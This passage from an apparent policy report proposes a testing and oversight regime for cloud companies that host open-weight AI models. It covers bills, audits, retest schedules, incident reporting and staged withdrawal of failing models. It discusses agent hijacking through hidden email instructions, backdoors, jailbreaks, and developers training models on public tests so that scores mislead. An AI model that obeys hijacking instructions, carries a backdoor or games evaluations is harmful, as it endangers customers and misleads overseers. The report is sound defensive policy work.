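The most ambitious was the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and submit to outside audits, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It would also have established CAISI in law. According to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, CAISI would have received $100 million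 a year for three years, well above Remler's estimate, but its guidelines would have remained voluntary.

The sponsors then divided the draft into smaller bills. Eleven cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to another committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the eleven bills could be recombined for a vote in December. On 2 December there was still no comprehensive federal law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

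The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Amazon might have duties for its own models, but apparently none for hosting Kimi K3. Moonshot could have duties if K3 exceeded the threshold, though an American regulator would struggle to enforce them in Beijing. Congress could bar hosts from offering a covered model unless its developer had complied or the host had done the required testing itself.

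The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to regulating hosts. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require covered companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, but only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A company offering such a system to others would be covered if its revenue from the system had reached $500 million the year before, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That might include a cloud company that hosts a very popular model. But hosts can already switch off a model they run, and the bill wouldn't require them to test it before listing it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

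A March draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would require providers of high-risk AI systems to undergo audits for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Auditing for such discrimination is different from testing whether a model repeats Beijing's claims, and it doesn't address backdoors or hijacking.

Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced, and Democrats will then control both chambers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. Supporters of a hosting standard would have a chance to add duties for hosts, but the bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and the administration has so far opposed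 binding rules.

### State laws

States don't need permission from Congress to regulate companies that do business with their residents, and they can act quickly. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from government devices within about a month of R1's release in January 2025. A state could require any host serving its residents to publish test results. If California did this, Amazon might find it simpler to publish the results for everyone.

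The disadvantage is that each of the 50 states could write a different test. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the December panel described by Keith that inconsistent rules would be particularly expensive for small businesses and could drive some services out of certain states. His trade group represents large technology companies, but small hosts would be worse off than its members because they would have fewer lawyers to compare the rules.

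The federal government may also override state laws. President Trump's December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's proposed version would override only weaker state laws. A state law on hosts might survive either version, since the original clause refers to developers, but the companies would probably dispute that in court.

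Courts could also reject a state law aimed only at Chinese models if it conflicted with federal policy towards China. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law restricting state purchases from companies that did business with Burma, because Congress had passed its own sanctions. A state rule covering every model of a certain capability would be less vulnerable to this kind of challenge.

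### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. In 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also proposed one that would give companies a significant say in safety reviews, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

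This arrangement could work well for the testing part of a hosting standard. The body could employ engineers from the companies that build filters and agents, and update its tests when attackers find new methods. Small hosts could share the cost of evaluating a model, provided membership fees were based on size.

FINRA has power because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it. An AI body without such a law could bind only the hosts that volunteered, and a host that disliked a decision could leave. Private standards sometimes work without a law. Shops, for example, must follow the card companies' security rules to accept cards. It is harder to name a private organisation that Amazon and Microsoft depend on in the same way.

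The members would also have conflicts of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Chinese open-weight models, while Amazon and Microsoft make money from hosting them. Either group could favour tests that helped its own business. Large hosts might also accept expensive requirements because the expense would hurt smaller rivals more. An AI version would need independent members and a government agency that could overturn its decisions.

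There is also a legal reason for such supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. The court thought the firm was likely to succeed in arguing that a private body couldn't make the final decision. An AI body that could shut a host out of the market would probably face the same challenge.

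### The administration's position

The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June 2026 set up a programme through which companies could submit their most advanced models for government review. On 4 August, White House officials told leading American companies that the programme would not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models, The Straits Times reported, citing unnamed sources. The government had not yet released the programme's safety framework and might keep it private, so a cloud host could not count on basing its own tests on it.

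Exempting these models from a voluntary programme has limited legal effect. Moonshot had no duty to submit K3 before the exemption and probably wouldn't have volunteered. CAISI also continued to test Chinese models, publishing its findings on GLM-5.3 in September. But the exemption meant hosts couldn't expect the programme to review the models they most needed help with.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the same week that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development and innovation" and be obsolete within 48 hours. That is a fair objection to a law that lists particular jailbreaks, but it is less convincing for requirements such as checking file hashes or keeping customers' data separate, which don't change each time someone releases a model.

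By November, the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that the aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support. In August, Remler had dismissed such labels as meaningless without good public evaluations. A traveller who read that Airbnb uses Qwen, for example, still wouldn't know whether an attacker could hijack the company's assistant.

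### What the companies and CNAS's author want

In the July industry letter, the signatories asked the government to let American companies keep using open models that the rest of the world can already get, subject to "proportionate safeguards". The letter doesn't mention China, as Remler observes. A ban on Chinese open-weight models would conflict with the request, but a hosting standard could satisfy it if the tests were affordable and hosts could still offer models that passed. Whether it did would also depend on which safeguards the companies considered proportionate, and many of them might object to having to withdraw popular models.

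Anthropic didn't sign. It opposes a "blanket ban on open-weights models" but wants policies to stop companies in "an authoritarian state seeking to overtake the US at the frontier" from distilling American models. *Regulate, Don't Ban* endorses Anthropic's call for mandatory safety testing but regards the distillation policy as an indirect way to remove the company's main open-source competitors. Both policies would help Anthropic commercially if Chinese developers couldn't meet the requirements, but a common test would at least give those developers a way to stay in the market.

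Remler would start with published tests and common standards, then restrict the models that are too risky. He thinks the test results would help those restrictions hold up in court. His position is stricter than the industry letter's because he would let the Commerce Department ban hosting. But all three positions are compatible with testing the most capable hosted models before customers use them.

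### Combining the options

In a practical sequence, NIST would write the guidelines first and the Defense Department would put them into contracts soon afterwards, as it did with SP 800-171. That would give hosts tested requirements while Congress considered extending them to commercial services. The Commerce Department could reserve its ICTS power for a developer or category of models that posed a specific foreign threat, because that power can't set a general baseline and the legal challenges could take years.

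| Option | Legal basis | Whom it could reach | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guidelines | NIST's founding statute | Any host that chooses to follow them | Months to draft | Voluntary, and dependent on political support and funding |
| Federal procurement | The government's power to set terms for its suppliers | Hosts that serve agencies or their contractors | Days for a directive; months or years for a contract clause | Hosts can keep a separate government catalogue |
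| ICTS order against one developer | IEEPA and the 2019 executive order | American companies dealing with the named developer | About three years for Kaspersky | Other developers are unaffected |
| ICTS rule for a category | IEEPA and the 2019 executive order | Hosts of covered models linked to foreign adversaries | Ten months for vehicles, plus time to comply | Cannot cover ordinary American models; open to legal challenge |
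| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Suppliers of American models or chips to foreigners | Days for a letter | Poorly suited to foreign models and published weights |
| Act of Congress | Congress's power over interstate and foreign commerce | Potentially every host that serves Americans | No main bill had passed by early December 2026 | Needs agreement between Congress and the president |
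| State law | States' general power to protect residents | Hosts that do business in the state | Months, if the legislature is sitting | Conflicting rules, and Congress may override them |
| Industry body | Members' contracts, or a new federal law | Its members, or every host if the law requires membership | Months if voluntary; longer if it needs a law | Members can leave or write rules that favour themselves |

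## Checking compliance and withdrawing a model that fails

A binding standard would still depend on someone checking that hosts follow it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines how the United States checks security rules in nuclear power, chemicals, health care and other industries. Its governance designs are meant to protect AI developers' systems from theft, misuse and tampering, so they need changes before they fit companies that host other developers' models.

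### What checks in other industries have missed

Mitch and colleagues identify four elements of a working compliance regime: an overseer with enough authority, staff and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to verify compliance; and a way to enforce it. Regimes that were weak in any of these had more security gaps. The researchers had too little public data on companies' security to determine which regime protects best.

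Enforcement is strong in nuclear power because a plant can't operate without a licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend. The commission focuses its inspections on plants that report repeated or serious problems.

The Department of Homeland Security's programme for chemical plants set 18 security goals and let each plant choose how to meet them, with inspectors reviewing its plan. But the department did not update its cybersecurity guidance for the plants for more than ten years, and its power to enforce the programme expired in 2023. A hosting standard would go out of date much faster, since a list of jailbreaks can be outdated within months, so it should set a date for revising each test.

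Health regulators had too few staff for the more than one million organisations their rules cover. The number of investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and was as low as 60 at one point, while complaints rose. A hosting standard would cover far fewer companies, though each might list hundreds of models.

The researchers outline three ways to oversee AI. Congress could make CAISI a regulator with the power to inspect developers of high-risk models, fine them and suspend their work. The government could extend FedRAMP, so that developers needed approval before federal agencies used their models. Or an industry consortium could certify companies that chose to join. The researchers expect regulation to give the most security at the highest cost, and a consortium to set weaker rules to avoid putting members off.

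The regulatory version sorts developers by the computation they used in training, and those below 10²³ operations could certify themselves. For hosts, the checks should also depend on which tools their models can use, because an attacker can hijack a small model too.

### Four ways to check a host

The simplest check is for the host to declare that it complies. The regulator sees a signed statement and perhaps some records, and the host pays only for its own staff's time. This check misses whatever the host has overlooked or hidden, and failures tend to emerge after a breach, a complaint or a tip from an employee. In the early years of the health rules, regulators relied mainly on self-assessment. When they began auditing a sample of organisations, they found that many lacked basic safeguards. In 2019, the Defense Department's auditors found that some contractors that had vouched for their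 own compliance hadn't set up multifactor authentication.

A declaration is enough for things that outsiders can easily see, such as an address for reporting flaws. For anything else, the regulator should inspect a random sample of hosts and protect employees who report false declarations.

Hosts could also publish their test results. To check them, outsiders would need the hash of the tested files, the settings, and the outcome of every attempt, including the failures. The host pays for the tests unless it can use results from the developer or another host. Problems show up when other testers can't reproduce a score, but most customers don't have the staff to try.

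A developer can train its model on a public test until the score no longer reflects how the model performs in ordinary use. The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro's public and private benchmark scores is consistent with such training but doesn't prove it. Evaluators can address this problem by keeping some questions private, replacing them regularly, and using only the private score to decide whether a model passes.

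An independent auditor can examine a host's records and live systems and interview its staff. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends such audits at least once a year. Many of its steps check documentation, including whether a policy exists and when somebody last reviewed it. An auditor could complete these steps without learning whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in an email. Others are more demanding, such as comparing a provider's list of models with its deployment records and examining a sample. A hosting audit should go further. The auditor could choose models at random from the live catalogue, repeat some of the tests, and try a harmless violation such as uploading a file in a banned format.

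An auditor that the host chooses and pays has a reason not to fail the host. Hosts could instead pay into a common fund that the regulator uses to hire and assign auditors. The regulator should also repeat a sample of the audits, because even an honest auditor can miss things. In the payment card industry, independent evaluations found that some scanning tools missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates.

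Existing audit rules do little to ensure that hosted models are audited. Illinois's audit law appears to concern developers of the most advanced models, so Amazon might need an audit of its own models but not of Kimi K3 on Bedrock. California's auditor registry, as drafted in the 2025 bill AB 1405, would require auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out state-mandated audits, and would let the public report misconduct. It would not by itself require any host or developer to undergo an audit. The Cloud Security Alliance wrote its guidelines for companies that develop, train and distribute models, so they exclude a host that only runs a model but might cover one that retrains it.

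Government testers don't depend on hosts for income, because taxpayers pay them. To test a model, they need its weights or access to the running model. CAISI reviews some models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI under voluntary agreements, as CNA reported in May 2026. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CAISI to develop mandatory reviews that large developers would have to pass to receive government contracts. The proposal covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, which probably includes Amazon and Microsoft. But the reviews would happen before a frontier model is released, and it isn't clear that they would apply to other developers' models in a cloud catalogue.

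A government also has its own interests. CAISI found that Chinese models were falling further behind American ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index showing a fairly constant gap, and suggests that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI and the index used different tests, so the disagreement doesn't prove bias. Still, CAISI's results would be more convincing if a foreign partner such as UK AISI reproduced the most important ones.

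| Check | What the checker must see | Who pays | What it can miss | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's declaration | A signed statement and supporting records | The host | Problems the host overlooked or hid | A breach, complaint, tip or spot check |
| Published results | The version, settings and every attempt | The host or developer | Training for the test; unreported attempts | Other testers get a different result |
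| Independent audit | Records, staff and live systems | The host, directly or through a common fund | Anything outside the auditor's sample | A finding with a deadline, or loss of a certificate |
| Government test | The weights or access to the model | Taxpayers | Weaknesses in a particular host's filters and settings | A published result, if officials release it |

A sensible arrangement would require published results for every covered model and a yearly audit of each large host. CAISI could then focus on the most capable models and on checking the auditors' work.

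### Testing within days of a release

Hosts may list a popular model within days of its release. Microsoft's catalogue offered K3 through Fireworks by 30 July 2026, three days after Moonshot published the weights. A test that took months would come too late for many customers, who would already have built the model into their products.

In *Red Lines*, Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish an assessment of each major Chinese model release within 72 hours. Officials would get any classified findings within 96 hours. The deadline would apply to new model families and to upgrades such as DeepSeek-R1-0528. The department would announce in advance which developers and systems it planned to evaluate, and would test for at least jailbreaks, agent hijacking and censorship.

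CAISI's recent assessments have taken longer than Remler's deadline. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI dated its assessment 8 July, 22 days later. The fastest assessment, of Kimi K3, took a week, more than twice the deadline. Because of the way K3 was hosted, UK AISI and CAISI ran only a limited set of hacking tests, which covered less than Remler's minimum.

Waiting for officials' approval can delay publication more than testing does. Remler writes in Just Security that officials held back CAISI's early results for DeepSeek-R1 for months. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models, including R1, in September 2025, about eight months after R1's release. More engineers would not have shortened the wait for approval. A rule could require CAISI to publish by a fixed date unless the secretary of commerce explained the delay in writing.

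Remler describes CAISI's budget as modest and its testing of Chinese models as ad hoc. In June he proposed spending at least $10–20 million a year on that testing alone. His August figure of $60 million was for CAISI's wider operations, and the draft Great American AI Act would have provided $100 million a year. If the seven developers in *Red Lines* each made four major releases a year, $10–20 million would provide about $360,000 to $710,000 per assessment. That might pay for a good preliminary test, but the same team would also have to retest updated models.

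A 72-hour deadline would be more realistic for a short preliminary report, with the full results to follow. American developers could make the deadline easier to meet by giving CAISI access before release. Chinese developers have less reason to cooperate, although testers got a head start on K3 because Moonshot launched it on its own service 11 days before publishing the weights.

### One model under two rules

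The following table uses Kimi K3 to show what difference the timing would make. The dates up to 30 July are real. The later ones assume that a full test takes 22 days from the publication of the weights, as CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 did, and that customers get 30 days to stop using the model if it fails.

| Date in 2026 | Test before listing | Provisional listing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 on its own service; hosts can try it there | The same |
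| 23 July | UK AISI and CAISI publish their hacking results | The same |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes the weights; the host starts its full test | The host also checks the files and runs a short screening test |
| 30 July | K3 is unavailable | The host lists K3 with a warning and restricted tools |
| 18 August | The host lists K3 if it passes | The host lifts the restrictions if K3 passes, or stops accepting new customers if it fails |
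| 17 September | No customers need to move | If K3 failed, the last customers must leave |

Testing before listing would have delayed K3's addition to Microsoft's catalogue by 19 days. It need not have delayed Amazon, which added K3 to Bedrock on 18 September. With provisional listing, customers could have started using K3 on 30 July, but if the model had failed the tests, some could have used it for 49 days.

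The delay also creates a security risk. During those 19 days, an impatient customer could have sent its data to Moonshot's service. Mitch and colleagues found something similar with FedRAMP, where some federal agencies used uncertified cloud services because approval took so long.

Provisional listing would suit most open-weight models, because keeping K3 off one cloud for three weeks does little to stop an attacker who can already download it. Restricting how K3 is used would do more to protect customers. Until the hijacking tests were finished, the host could offer K3 for writing and summarising but not connect it to tools that send email or change files. But the host should finish the misuse tests before listing a closed model with dangerous capabilities, because attackers can't get that model elsewhere.

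A provisional listing also needs an end date, or a slow host could leave it in place indefinitely. If the results aren't ready after 30 days, the host could stop accepting new customers until they are.

### When a model needs another test

A pass applies only to the version and settings that the host tested. The standard should require a new test when the weights change, or when the host weakens a default filter or gives the model new tools. A change to the tools might require only the hijacking test.

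Outside events can also make a result out of date. If someone publishes a jailbreak that works on most models, the host should try it on its catalogue within a few days. An incident or a correction by the original tester should also prompt a retest. Hosts that rely on another organisation's results therefore need to know when those results change. For example, UK AISI and CAISI updated their page on K3 in August, nearly three weeks after publishing it.

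The Cloud Security Alliance recommends extra audits after significant changes, such as retraining. It also tells auditors to check that a provider has retested a corrected model, with simulated attacks where appropriate. Retesting is useful because training a model to resist one attack can leave it open to a slightly different one.

RAND's federal approval scheme might let an approval last two years, with reassessment after major updates. Two years is too long for a hosted model, because attack methods change much faster and K3's successor arrived in four months. It would be better to retest hosted models at least once a year and run automated checks every quarter on those with dangerous capabilities or powerful tools.

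### Reporting incidents

Under RAND's proposal for government regulation, developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours of discovering them and summarise less serious ones every quarter. For hosts, serious incidents would include an unexplained change to a model's weights, one customer's data appearing in another's answers, evidence of a backdoor, and attackers hijacking several customers' agents. A single blocked jailbreak attempt wouldn't count.

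The first report can be short, giving the model, the time of the attack, the known damage and what the host has done. The host could supply the cause and the number of affected customers later, because requiring a full explanation within 72 hours would encourage guesswork and take engineers away from stopping the attack.

Since the reporting deadline starts when the host discovers a problem, a host that never looks for problems would have little to report. Auditors should therefore check whether the host's monitoring works, for example by planting a harmless change in a test account. The regulator should also treat a lack of reports from a large host as a reason to inspect it.

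Other hosts may be running the same model. Remler proposes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency establish a centre where AI companies share information about attacks, with initial funding of $10–15 million. A host could use it to share the details of an attack without revealing which customer was affected. Remler also wants the Justice Department to clarify that companies taking part in good faith wouldn't break antitrust law.

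Health regulators also publish a list of data breaches that affect more than 500 people. A similar list for hosts would help customers compare them, but it could make a careful host look worse than one that detects fewer problems. The list should therefore include how the host found each problem and how long it took to respond.

### Warning customers

When a model fails a retest, the host has to tell customers in time for them to act. An email to whoever opened the account may go to someone who has left the company, so the host should also notify a named security contact and show the warning in the model catalogue. It should also add a machine-readable notice to the model's responses so that customers' software can raise an alert.

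A useful warning to customers gives the exact version of the model, the test it failed, the uses at risk and the date access will end. The host should also recommend interim steps, such as disconnecting the model's tools or requiring a person to approve its actions. The host may need to withhold the working attack until customers have had time to protect themselves.

Customers who build the model into products need to warn their own customers. A hosting standard can't easily require this of a company that isn't a host, but the host can require it by contract. The contract should cover retrained and renamed versions, because people using those are the least likely to recognise the original model's name in a warning.

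### Withdrawing a model from working products

The host can turn off a managed model in minutes, but a customer may need months to replace it, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns. The replacement may answer in a different format, use tools differently or make mistakes that the old model didn't. A bank that replaces the model behind its customer service has to test the whole service again.

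A staged withdrawal would usually do less damage than an immediate one. The host would stop accepting new customers on the day it confirmed the failure, and restrict the affected tools for existing customers. It would then offer a tested alternative and let customers run the two models side by side. Before the final shutdown, the host could switch the old model off for ten minutes at an announced time. Customers who had forgotten a product depended on it would find out while the host could still turn it back on.

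A host that discovers a working backdoor, or a hijacking attack already in use, may not be able to wait 30 days. It should disconnect the model's tools immediately, and turn off the model itself if that isn't enough. Hospitals and other customers that can't tolerate an interruption should have a second model ready. The standard could require hosts to help these customers practice switching models once a year, which would also show how long the switch takes.

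When a host withdraws a model, it should automatically send a customer's requests to a different one only if the customer has agreed to this and tested the replacement. A silent switch would keep the service running, but the substitute might misread a medical note or approve a payment that the original would have refused.

The host can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded, but a repository could warn the account holders who downloaded them. A host could also search the records of each model's ancestry to find retrained versions of the failed model in its own catalogue, and test them all.

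### Appeals

A model that meets the standard can still fail a test. The tester might have used a damaged copy, or a model close to the limit might have failed by chance. The host needs a way to challenge the result, and so does the developer, because withdrawal could cost Moonshot its revenue share even though Amazon runs the model.

RAND's consortium would have a neutral panel for disputes between companies and auditors. A similar panel for hosted models could appoint a different laboratory to repeat the disputed test, using the same pass mark and a number of attempts fixed in advance. The panel could aim to decide within two weeks. The party that appealed would pay and be refunded if it won. Letting hosts keep requesting tests until the model passed would defeat the purpose of testing.

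The temporary restrictions should stay in place during the appeal if the failure could cause serious harm. Otherwise a host could keep selling a dangerous model just by appealing. In less serious cases, existing customers could keep using the model, with a warning that the result is in dispute. The panel should publish its reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

### Penalties

Regulators in the industries that Mitch and colleagues studied seldom use their harshest penalties, and usually give a company time to correct a problem first. The researchers suggest 30 days for critical failures and 90 for moderate ones. If a developer didn't comply, the regulator could fine it, suspend some of its operations and publicise the violation. The regulator would need the legal authority described in the previous section to apply such penalties to hosts.

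Their example fines start at $100,000 for problems such as late incident reports and rise to $10 million or more for wilful negligence or failures throughout a company's systems. They suggest capping the total at a percentage of annual revenue, such as 2 per cent. At that rate, even the smallest fine would exceed the cap for a host with revenue under $5 million, and only companies with revenue of at least $500 million could be fined the full $10 million. The cap protects small hosts from ruin, but a host with revenue of $2 million could treat its maximum fine of $40,000 as a cost of doing business. Suspending its right to list new models would deter such a host better.

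The standard should punish concealment much more severely than a failed test. If Microsoft tested a model, found a serious weakness and promptly withdrew the model, a fine would discourage other hosts from looking for weaknesses. A host that ran the test repeatedly and published only the pass, or kept selling the model without a warning, would deserve a large fine.

### Liability protection

Legal protection could give hosts a reason to exceed the minimum effort. Since 2018, Ohio has let businesses that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard use this as a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches. A similar law for hosted models could let a host defend itself by showing that it had tested the model properly, published the results, and acted on failures and incidents within the deadlines.

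Giving compliant hosts complete immunity from liability would leave victims to bear their own losses and remove much of the hosts' reason to fix problems that the tests don't cover. A narrower option is to protect compliant hosts from punitive damages but still let victims claim their actual losses. A host would lose this protection if it had made a false declaration or ignored a known danger. The protection would cover only the tested version of a model, so a host that changed the model would have to retest it to stay protected.
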